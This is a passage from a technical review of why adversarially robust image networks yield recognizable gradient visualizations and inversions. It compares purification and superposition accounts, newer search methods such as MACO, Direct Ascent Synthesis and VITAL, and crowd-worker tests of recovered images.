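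The last two rows show what a gradient search would do. The gradient of $w \cdot x$ with respect to the image is $w$, so the search moves along $w$, and the smallest change that raises the output by 1 is $w / \|w\|_2^2$. For the weights (1, 10), this is a change of 0.0099 in the visible pattern and 0.0990 in the imperceptible one, so the search meets its objective without a change that a person can see. For the weights (1, 0.1), the imperceptible part is still 0.0990, but the visible part grows to 0.990, so the search must produce the visible pattern to meet its objective. This change is also ten times longer than the first and more than six times the training radius. Similarly, matching a representation in a real robust network takes changes far longer than 3.0.

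Doubling all the weights doubles the average margin without changing a single answer, so average margins are not quite a fair comparison. Adding noise lets us compare accuracy instead. Suppose the two strengths vary independently around their averages, each following a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for the visible strength and 0.1 for the imperceptible one. The two patterns are then equally reliable, and (1, 10) is the most accurate choice for unaltered images. It labels 92% of them correctly, compared with 84% for (1, 0.1). Against the adversary, (1, 10) is right 64% of the time and (1, 0.1) is right 80% of the time. Robust training thus gives up a useful signal because it is faint, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as happens with robust image classifiers.

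The example assumes that the faint pattern is the one people can't see, but the adversary's changes are limited by their length, not their visibility. Robust training would also discard a faint pattern that people do notice, such as fine whiskers, and keep a strong one that means nothing to them. The example's model is also linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and whatever holds near an image also holds far away. In a deep network, the gradient changes at every step of the search. The example has one output and two fixed patterns, whereas a real network learns its own features, and inversion has to match thousands of units that the training objective does not constrain individually.

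### From weights to gradients

Part of the calculation carries over to networks. Near any image, a small change of length $\varepsilon$ can lower a smooth function's output by about $\varepsilon$ times the length of its gradient, so adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on gradients. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and an objective closely related to adversarial training. They let the numbers of training images and hidden units grow while the radius shrinks to zero at a matching rate. The trained networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate ones, minimizes

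$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_{*}\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The first term is the average size of the gradient over the data. The second measures the classifier's complexity by the size of the weights needed to build it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The norm marked with a star depends on the attack. If the attack limits the straight-line length of the change, the penalty uses the gradient's straight-line length. If the attack limits the change to each pixel separately, the penalty is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which favours gradients that are zero at most pixels. In experiments, adversarial training lowered this sum and made the gradients sparser.

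However, a sparse gradient need not resemble anything recognizable, and the theorem describes a limit in which robustness does not reduce accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 that produced recognizable inversions on ImageNet was far from that limit, because it had lost 18 percentage points of accuracy.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer another account of input gradients. They argue that the gradients must lie roughly along the set of natural images if a network's output changes less when an image moves away from that set than when it moves along it. They measured alignment with human perception by how closely a network's gradients resembled those of generative models, and found that this measure correlated well with the property across networks made robust by several training methods.

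### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analysed how a network learns its features in the first place. They model an image as

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

where the columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are basic patterns, $z$ gives the strength of each pattern in the image, and $\xi$ is noise. Each image contains only about $k$ of the $d$ patterns, with $k$ smaller than the square root of $d$. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, so none contains part of another. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the pattern strengths, with weights $w^{\star}_j$ of similar size. The network has one hidden layer with somewhat more units than there are patterns. Each unit stays off until its input passes a threshold.

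They proved that after standard training, many units have weights that look, up to scale, like this:

$$w \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right) \sum_{j' \ne j} w^{\star}_{j'} M_{j'}$$

Here $\Theta(k/d)$ means "of the order of $k/d$". The unit has learned one clean pattern, $M_j$, plus a tiny amount of every other pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call this second part a dense mixture.

The mixture matters because an attack can use all its patterns at once, which ordinary images almost never do. If there are 10,000 patterns and 25 appear in any one image, each unwanted pattern has a weight of roughly 0.0025, ignoring constant factors. An ordinary image of length 1 contains only 25 patterns, and their contributions partly cancel, so the mixture shifts the unit's input by about 0.0025. A change of length 1 that contains a little of all 10,000 patterns, each with the matching sign, shifts it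 by about 0.25, a hundred times as much.

The mixture forms because each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, as the weighted sum of all the patterns does. Standard training does not remove the mixture because it hardly affects the output for ordinary images. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the resulting network labels nearly all unaltered images correctly and nearly all attacked ones wrongly, even with unlimited training data, so overfitting is not the cause. The mixture depends on the data and not on the random starting weights, so separately trained networks acquire the same weakness. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

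Adversarial training supplies images that contain the mixture, so keeping it now raises the loss. In the theorem, further adversarial training makes the same network robust while changing only a vanishing share of the weights' squared length. The training mostly keeps the network's existing features and cleans them, hence the name "purification".

The theory also corrects the two-weight example by showing that no linear classifier can withstand even very small attacks on this kind of data, because an attacker can spread the change over all the patterns and the classifier adds up every contribution. A unit with a threshold can filter out weak inputs and still respond fully to strong ones. In the example with 10,000 patterns, a linear classifier fails against changes of length around 0.01, while a classifier with thresholds can withstand changes approaching 0.2, again ignoring constants.

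### What the purification experiments show

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on AlexNet and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10. To visualize a unit, they started from a random image and took 2,000 steps up the gradient. They did not blur or jitter the image, but they added a weak pull toward mid-grey (or toward black in one set of pictures). The images for deep units were meaningless in the standard ResNet-34 and much clearer in the robust version. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that their theory explains this difference, because robust training removes a mixture of every pattern that would not look like anything recognizable.

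That goes further than the theorem, in which the mixture is a small part of each unit's weights. With the rough numbers above, it makes up about 6% of their squared length, so a picture of a standard unit should show mostly its clean pattern with some noise on top. The mixtures would have to build up from layer to layer to produce the meaningless pictures seen in deep layers. Allen-Zhu and Li expect something of this kind and call it hierarchical purification, but they leave the theory to future work. We also can't tell from the model whether a person would recognize the clean patterns.

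In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether robust training keeps a network's features. They took a robust ResNet-34, froze the layers below a chosen one and reset the rest to random weights. They then trained these upper layers normally and afterwards adversarially. At the chosen layer, most units' weights pointed in similar directions before and after the adversarial stage, and in quite different directions from the random starting weights. This fits the theory, but some of the similarity may reflect how short the adversarial stage was. They ended it as soon as accuracy matched that of the original robust network, because longer training could have changed the units more. After the normal stage, the network labelled 0% of attacked images correctly even though its lower layers were robust, so the upper layers alone can make a network vulnerable.

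Rebuilding 100 images from as few features as possible took fewer robust features than standard ones. Rebuilding adversarial changes from robust features took more features when the changes were made against a standard network than against a robust one. This supports the claim that attacks on standard networks are dense. Neither test measures whether people recognize the features, and the clarity of the visualizations was judged only by eye.

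### Superposition

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the network has room for every pattern, but another explanation assumes that room is limited. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, not to a single unit. A layer with $n$ units has at most $n$ perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than $n$ features in that layer must let some of them overlap, which is called superposition.

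Suppose feature $i$ has direction $f_i$, of length 1, and strength $a_i$. Reading off feature $j$ from the activations $h$ gives

$$f_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The sum is interference from other features, and it is usually small because most features are absent from any given image. An attacker can add a little of many features at once, choosing the signs so that all the terms in the sum have the same sign. The same overlap could spoil a visualization, since maximizing a unit that represents several features may produce an image with a bit of each.

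Elhage and colleagues raised the link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used toy networks trained to reconstruct 100 input features from 20 hidden units. Such networks pack in more features when each feature is rarer. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with different feature frequencies and attacked each with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the amount of packing, except for a dip where the features sat in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained new networks adversarially on the same data. These packed in fewer features, and in the one pair of networks they examined closely, the standard network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. In the toy setting, then, packing and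 robustness each affect the other.

Nobody can directly count the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long, learned list of features. They applied them to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet at radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of entries allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis. But robust networks may also record less detail, which could make their activations easier to rebuild. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the ResNet-18 result relies on a different proxy from the toy experiments.

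In a related test, images altered by a multi-step attack activated an average of 351 autoencoder features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for unaltered images. We would expect this increase if attacks work by adding a little of many features.

Gorton and Lewis list the interpretable units of robust networks as one of the facts that superposition could explain, since a unit that doesn't have to represent several features can respond to just one. Their experiments cover vulnerability, packing, reconstruction error and the number of active features, but not how interpretable the units are.

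### Later tests of superposition

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed that overlap between features is enough to cause adversarial examples. Its toy networks squeezed the input through a narrow layer, then had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence. The attacks found by gradient descent closely matched the ones calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was wide enough for each class to have its own perpendicular direction, all 1,000 attacks failed.

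Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, they used the overlaps between class directions in this layer to predict how each attack would shift the scores of the classes not involved in it. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, so these overlaps cannot be their only cause. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They did not measure the visual clarity of the features, and they leave the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work.

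*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features a robust toy network drops. The setup again had 100 features and 20 hidden units, but 30 features were strong (scaled by 6) and 70 were faint (scaled by 0.2). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four feature frequencies tested, while the standard network dropped none at two of them. This closely resembles the two-weight example, where robust training drops the faint signal, though the thirtyfold gap in strength makes the split very clean. Whether less superposition makes real robust networks easier to interpret remains an open question, as Elimadi notes.

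The main contrary evidence comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Ten equally active features give $F = 10$, while ten features with nearly all the activity in one give a value close to 1. Across several small networks and datasets, adversarial training sometimes raised $F$ and sometimes lowered it. $F$ could double with two classes and fall by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them.

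In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deepest layers, which are closest to the representation that Engstrom and colleagues visualized, gained up to four times as many. Boychev's recognizable frog unit also came from a robust ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with different training settings. If robust units were clear only because the network had fewer features to pack, we would not expect clear units in layers that gained features. Results on ImageNet may differ, because harder tasks shifted the effect toward fewer features in Bereska's experiments. Bereska and colleagues say that their findings complicate simple accounts of why robust networks look interpretable, and that settling the matter requires measures of interpretability, which they did not use.

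In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi studied a language model instead of an image network, training two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text, one normally and one adversarially. A sparse autoencoder rebuilt the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer features were active on a test of grammar and names. But the part of the network needed to reproduce the behaviour was not always smaller. Reproducing 85% of the behaviour took 1,000 connections in both copies, while 90% took 1,000 in the robust copy and 4,000 in the standard one. Easier reconstruction is therefore an imperfect guide to how simply a network works.

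### Where the explanations disagree

Purification and superposition make different predictions about a standard network with plenty of room. If the problem is overlap caused by a lack of room, as superposition holds, such a network should be robust, and its units should give clear pictures without adversarial training. If gradient descent adds a dense mixture regardless, as purification holds, the extra room will not help. Both predictions have some support. Stevinson's toy networks became immune once they had enough room, while Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a network with more units than patterns, and no overlap between the patterns, is still vulnerable. These results don't contradict each other because the tasks and networks differ. The obvious test on images is to widen a standard classifier, check that the overlap falls and see whether unregularized visualizations become clearer. None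 of these studies did this, though Bereska and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 and counted features rather than visualizing them.

The explanations also differ on what happens to individual features. In the linear example and Elimadi's toy networks, adversarial training removes the faint ones. In the purification account, it keeps the features and removes the mixture from each. Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison of weights favours purification, but it covers a short run of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A study could track each unit through a longer run and have people judge whether its pictures from before and after training show the same thing.

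Sparse autoencoders may not be able to distinguish between the two explanations. A dense mixture gives every unit a small response to every pattern, so removing the mixture could also make the activations easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis's result on ResNet-18 would then fit either explanation.

If the shared-invariance argument is right, the choice of allowed changes should matter, and training a network to ignore changes that people notice should not make its features more human-like. Allen-Zhu and Li compared four attacks that differed in norm and strength, and found purification with all of them and more with stronger attacks. But all four were meant to stay small enough for people to ignore, so the comparison does not test this prediction.

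*Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a method that rewires an already trained network, without adversarial training, so that each channel responds to one thing. This makes feature visualizations clearer, which supports the idea that they are less clear when channels respond to a mixture of things. It does not show that robust training works by reducing this mixing, since visualizations could become clearer for other reasons.

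## Is the method free of priors, and can ordinary networks now match it?

The prior enters during training, when somebody chooses which changes to an image the network must ignore. The search then adds no further assumption about what images look like. So two claims by Engstrom and colleagues that seem to conflict can both be true. They call robustness a prior in their title and conclude that adversarial training induces a "human prior" over the features a network learns. They also write that their visualizations avoid priors and are "fully based on the model itself".

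### Changing the search or changing the network

A formula helps to locate the assumption. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe visualization as drawing images with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation under study, $\beta$ sets the weight of the activation, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most probable image maximizes $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$. An ordinary regularizer is a rough substitute for $\log p(x)$. A plain search omits that term, which treats every possible array of pixel values as equally likely, including noise. Adversarial training replaces $s$, the function that the search maximizes, but the search still omits $\log p(x)$.

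The plain search has an advantage because it uses no smoothness penalty or generator. If it produces stripes for a unit of a robust network, the stripes can't have come from either of those. Engstrom and colleagues add that a regularizer may suppress useful features the network has.

But the picture is faithful only to the robust network, and the user may want to explain a standard one, which has different weights and is more accurate. Croce and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They reconstructed 100 everyday photographs from the embeddings of a robust CLIP model, then used several networks to compare each reconstruction with its photograph. The average cosine similarity was 1.00 in the robust model but only 0.70 in the original CLIP model from which they had made the robust one, even though the training had explicitly pulled the new embeddings toward the old ones. Reconstructions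 from the original model look like noise, yet their similarity to the photographs in that model was 0.99.

For the original model, then, the noise matches the photograph much more closely than the recognizable picture does. Using the recognizable picture to explain the original model leaves out the patterns that model responds to most strongly. Deploying the robust network instead avoids this problem but lowers accuracy.

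### What remains in any search

Dropping the regularizer still leaves several choices to make. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the search needs a learning rate and a stopping criterion. The problem has many local maxima, so these settings can affect which image the search finds. The seed matters too, and Teterwak and colleagues say the result of regularized inversion on standard networks depends strongly on the random starting point.

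Some of these choices partly act as regularizers. Starting the search from grey and clipping every pixel value to between 0 and 1 has much of the effect of Mahendran and Vedaldi's norm penalty. Croce and colleagues go further by keeping the image within a distance of 100 from a nearly grey seed, and they state that this limit acts as a regularizer. Changing every pixel value from mid-grey to black or full intensity would move the image a distance of 194, so the limit excludes many high-contrast images.

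The architecture contributes as well, because the position invariance of convolutional layers is itself a built-in prior.

None of this explains the contrast between robust and standard networks in the MIT experiments, because both kinds had the same architecture and went through the same search. But it does narrow the meaning of "without priors" to "without an image prior in the search objective".

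### MACO

Since 2019, other researchers have instead kept the standard network and improved the search. Fel and colleagues first asked why the Fourier parameterization of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert fails on newer networks. They used it to make images for all 1,000 class scores of a vision transformer and found that the images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess with older networks such as VGG.

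Their method, magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), removes the excess by force. Each of the waves that add up to an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over a set of photographs $\mathcal{D}$ and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

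$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\!\left[ s\!\left(\tau\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right) \right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. At each of 256 steps, the program adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value and crops the image to a random region that covers about a quarter of it on average.

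Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older Fourier method on three standard networks, using 500 images per method, each made to maximize one class score. They measured how far each image lay from real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the images as a set and a set of photographs, and recorded how often six other classifiers recognized the intended class. The last column below averages the six classifiers. Each cell gives MACO first and the Fourier method second.

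| Network | Distance from class photographs (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Recognized by other classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81 / 40 |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64 / 40 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91 / 38 |

The last column is the most impressive, because an adversarial pattern made for one network would rarely lead six others to the right class out of 1,000. FID improves only slightly, and hardly at all on ResNetV2.

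Fixing the magnitudes also isn't enough alone to make the images look natural. When the researchers removed the random crops and noise on FlexiViT, MACO's FID rose from 208 to 325, slightly worse than the Fourier method's 313 without its own transformations. The class score also rose, from 5.05 to 11.7. The transformations therefore make the images look more natural by keeping the search away from the images with the highest class scores.

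MACO needs no trained generator, but it does use an image prior, taken directly from photographs. Hardly any photograph has exactly the average magnitudes that MACO imposes, so when Fel and colleagues use it to invert the penultimate layer of a standard ViT, the search cannot return the original photograph. They acknowledge a related problem in visualization, where showing a spurious feature faithfully may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum.

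### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed the parameterization without excluding any images. They write the image as a sum of components at many resolutions:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left( \sum_{r=1}^{224} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r) \right)$$

$P_1$ is a single coloured pixel, $P_2$ is a picture of 2 by 2 pixels, and so on up to the full 224 by 224. The program enlarges each component to full size and adds them together, and the tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. With every resolution included, the search adjusts about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the image has pixel values. The full-size component could represent any image by itself, so the others only change the path the search takes.

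The low-resolution components favour broad shapes during optimization. Each cell of the 28 by 28 component covers a block of 64 pixels in the final image. If the gradients for all 64 pixels point towards brighter values, they add up and the cell changes quickly. If they form a fine pattern of brighter and darker values, they cancel and the cell barely changes. Adversarial noise consists largely of such fine patterns, so it grows more slowly than large shapes do.

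Fort and Whitaker applied this to CLIP models that had no adversarial training. The search maximizes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and a target embedding, which can come from a text description or a photograph. At each of 100 steps, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each copy by up to 56 pixels in each direction, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and averages the gradients from three CLIP models.

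With text targets, the search produced coherent pictures of scenes such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland and Cambridge on a winter night, and repeated runs gave different versions of the same scene. With photographs as targets, it recovered the main elements, colours and layout from embeddings of 512 numbers, one for every 294 pixel values. The plain search fails at this task on standard networks. The researchers also used the method for inpainting, where it filled in a missing part of a city skyline, and to generate national flags, which were imperfect but recognizable.

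They compared three versions of the search. Changing pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding the transformations and the three models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and then adding the multi-resolution components gave a natural-looking picture. They report that both the components and the transformations are necessary. Using three models instead of one helped only marginally, although some CLIP models gave poor images for reasons they could not identify.

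The evidence consists of sample pictures, without scores or a count of failures. Many of the text prompts also contain extra terms, such as a subtracted multiple of the embedding for "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tends to spell out the description in letters. CLIP's training data was also much larger and more varied than ImageNet, so its success doesn't guarantee that the same search would work on a standard ResNet-50.

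### Other methods of 2025 and 2026

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximizing activations. Their search makes the activations inside the network resemble those that real photographs produce. For each channel in a few chosen layers, the program sorts the channel's $n$ activations from lowest to highest and minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\right)^2$$

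where $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$th value for the new image and $b_{(i)}$ is the average $i$th value over a set of reference photographs. Sorting discards the positions, so the loss compares how often each strength of activation occurs and not where. This discourages repeated copies of an object, because extra copies would produce too many high activations. For a class, the references are random photographs of it. For an inner unit, they are the image patches that activate it most, and the program gives more weight to activations that matter for that unit. The method also uses total variation and a penalty on large pixel values.

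Görgün and colleagues tested the images by classifying them with a separate CLIP model. The table shows the percentage of images for which CLIP's top prediction was correct. The last column gives the same percentage for real photographs that the network under study had classified correctly.

| Standard network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
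| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

VITAL comes close to real photographs on most networks and surpasses them on one. MACO does much worse here than in the benchmark by its inventors, Fel and colleagues. The standard ResNet-50 recognized only 29% of the MACO images made to maximize its own class scores, whereas in the earlier benchmark other classifiers recognized about 91% of those made for ResNetV2. The two tests used different networks, image sizes and software, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the gap makes it hard to say how well MACO works in general.

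Zhou and colleagues list both MACO and VITAL among the methods whose regularizers can leave artifacts. They instead sample from $q(x)$ directly with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and use the gradient of the activation to steer each step. They apply this to features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. With a small $\beta$, the images look ordinary but reveal little about the feature. Raising $\beta$ strengthens the activation but makes the images less natural. The method makes this trade-off explicit, but it again relies on a learned prior, because the diffusion model supplies $p(x)$.

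Another successor, *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), generates images from a standard, unmodified CLIP model by searching over the weights of a small network that represents the image. Different layers of this network are assigned different frequencies, so that coarse structure tends to form before detail. The method still uses robustness, though not in the CLIP model: it starts from an adversarially robust initialization to stabilize the search.

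### Robust and standard networks under the same improved search

Robust networks can keep their advantage over standard ones when both use a better search, which suggests that standard networks lack more than a good search. Croce and colleagues found this for images generated from text. With a plain search, the original CLIP model gave mostly noise, while the robust versions gave recognizable subjects. The researchers then improved the search by optimizing 32 altered views of the image at once for 1,000 steps, randomly changing the colours, shifting the image and cutting out patches. With this search, the original model also produced interpretable images, but those from the robust models were still clearly better and had much less high-frequency noise.

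This is direct evidence that the search explains part of the gap and the network another part. The evidence is limited to one family of models and a few pictures, which the researchers judged themselves. They also point out that averaging over many views changes the problem being solved. CLIP normally embeds one unaltered image, and an image that scores well on average over 32 altered views may not be the best match when embedded unaltered.

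Their scores for plain inversion are more systematic, because they used a different kind of model to score the reconstructions. When scored with the original DINO model, the average similarity between photographs and their reconstructions was 0.07 for the original CLIP model, compared with 0.43 and 0.49 for the two robust CLIP models. When scored with the original CLIP model, it was 0.26 for the original DINO and 0.52 for the robust DINO. Scoring images from Direct Ascent Synthesis and MACO in the same way would show how much a better search narrows the gap between original and robust models.

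### What unclear pictures can prove

These results show that a standard network can produce noise under a plain search and a recognizable scene under a different one, with the same weights. The unclear MIT pictures therefore don't prove that standard networks have poor features. The decoder experiments had already suggested this for inversion.

The case is less settled for single units. Engstrom and colleagues argued that the last-layer units of standard networks remain hard to recognize even with regularizers, but they compared against methods from 2017. Görgün and colleagues have since visualized units near the end of a standard ResNet-50 and labelled them as zebra stripes, dogs' ears and legs. But they chose the three units most relevant to each class and used real image patches as references. None of these researchers compared randomly chosen units of a standard and a robust network using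 the same modern search method.

### Can the search supply the structure?

Defenders of the robust-network approach can reply that a parameterization may itself create the structure that makes a picture look good. Fort and Whitaker offer the frequency spectrum of their images as evidence that the search reaches natural solutions. As in photographs, the power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the number of cycles across the image. But a short calculation suggests that summing the components would produce this spectrum even from a gradient with no structure.

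A component of size $r$ can represent a wave only if $r$ is at least $2f$, and each of its cells adds up the gradient over $(224/r)^2$ pixels. Ignoring the details of resizing and the tanh, the search therefore amplifies a wave by

$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224}\left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2 \approx \frac{224^2}{2f} - 224$$

The strength is about 6,500 for a wave with 4 cycles and 3,000 for one with 8. Doubling the frequency roughly halves the strength and so cuts the power to about a quarter, which is the $1/f^2$ pattern. The natural spectrum is therefore weak evidence about CLIP. MACO's search fixes the spectrum completely.

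A natural spectrum does not specify what a volcano looks like, however. The components start without any picture of one, so its plume and slopes must come from CLIP. VITAL's references are a more serious concern because they show the class itself. The network still determines how activations become pixels, but a beak may appear in the image because the reference photographs contained beaks, even if the unit does not depend on them.

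Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) provide a useful control in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, although they had a different purpose. They used Direct Ascent Synthesis on Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes text and images together. For each of over 100 concepts, they took the model's activations for a word at a given layer and searched for an image that produced similar activations there. They then prompted another model, GPT-5, to identify what the image showed, giving it only the category, such as "animal". For images made from layer 1 activations, GPT-5 correctly identified more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons. For layers 15 and 20, it identified almost none of the concepts in nearly every category.

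The same parameterization failed at those layers, so it does not produce recognizable objects for every target. In a separate measurement, the model's activations for "apple" and "orange" at roughly layers 15 to 22 were more similar to those for white noise than to those for photographs of either fruit. The objective itself therefore favoured noise, which may explain the failure. The control is imperfect because the researchers used two sets of search settings for different layers, and GPT-5 recognized many images that people would not easily recognize. Wybitul and colleagues also stress that a failed search doesn't show that a layer lacks the visual information.

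The control doesn't show whether a parameterization can join scattered features into a whole object. Researchers could test this with networks trained on images without whole objects. They would cut ImageNet photographs into tiles, shuffle the tiles within each photograph, and train one standard and one robust network on the results. They would train a second pair on intact photographs, then run each search on all four networks. People who didn't know which network an image came from would judge whether it showed a whole animal or separate parts.

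If a search produced whole animals even for the networks trained on shuffled tiles, the search itself would have to be the source of that arrangement. If it instead produced separate parts for those networks and whole animals for the others, the difference would have to come from what the networks had learned. VITAL would need the same reference photographs for all four networks, because shuffling the references too would change the search as well as the network.

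## Do people see the recovered images as the originals?

Engstrom and colleagues judged their inversions by eye, printing each target beside its reconstruction. Teterwak's group asked only four other people, and about images from a learned decoder. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test on images recovered by gradient search, to resolve a contradiction in earlier work. Some researchers had found that the late layers of standard networks give nearly the same representation to images that look nothing alike, while others had recovered recognizable images from those layers. Nanda and colleagues argue that these results differed mainly because the searches used different objectives, not because the networks differed.

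### Three searches for the same representation

All their searches start from random pixel values and minimize

$$\frac{\|R(x)-R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2} + \lambda\, Q(x)$$

where $x_2$ is the target photograph and $\lambda$ sets the weight of an extra term $Q$. They compared three versions of $Q$.

With $Q = 0$, the search is the plain inversion that Engstrom's group used.

The natural-looking version favours images that resemble photographs. Nanda and colleagues tried smoothness penalties, blurring, the Fourier parameterization, and random changes of colour, scale and rotation during the search. They report results for the random changes because these gave the best-looking images.

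The adversarial version sets $Q(x) = -\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x_2)$. Minimizing the objective then pushes the image away from the target in LPIPS, a proxy for how different two images look to a person. The goal is to find an image that has the target's representation but looks like something else. Nanda and colleagues call the term an adversarial regularizer, although it does the opposite of what most regularizers do.

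### What crowd workers chose

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, judged the images that the plain search recovered for 100 targets per network. Three people completed each survey. In the forced-choice task, workers decided whether a recovered image looked more like the target or more like the seed, the noise from which the search started. Scores range from 0%, where every recovered image looked more like its seed, to 100%, where every one looked more like its target.

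In the matching task, workers matched recovered images to three targets, so guessing would score about 33%. For robust ImageNet networks, Nanda and colleagues added a harder version using three photographs that people in an earlier study had rated as similar. They also used LPIPS to make the same forced choices. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Network | Forced choice, people | Forced choice, LPIPS | Matching, people | Harder matching, people |
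|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 99.5 | 53.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | 93.2 | 53.4 | 96.0 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet, robust VGG16 | 95.5 | 59.4 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 38.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, robust DenseNet-121 | 98.7 | 91.8 | 97.6 | – |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 87.3 | 97.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, robust Inception-V3 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 84.5 | – |
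| CIFAR-10, robust VGG16 | 38.8 | 4.0 | 55.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 38.6 | – |

On ImageNet, the contrast that Engstrom and colleagues saw by eye is almost total. For the standard ResNet-50, workers chose the target only 5.3% of the time, and even those choices probably came from one person. The reported spread between workers is what we would get if one of the three chose the target 16% of the time and the other two never did.

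The forced choice is easy to pass, though, because the alternative is an image of random pixels, so a blurry patch in roughly the right colours might be enough. The harder matching task is more informative, and a score of 97.1% there means that images recovered from the robust ResNet-50 keep enough detail to tell similar photographs apart.

Neither task shows that a person would mistake the recovered image for the original. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* tested this more directly with 12 people and inversions of a robust and a standard ResNet-50. In one task, people looked at the centre of the screen while three images appeared one after another off to the side, each for a tenth of a second, and then picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw one image in the centre and then picked its match from two images at the sides.

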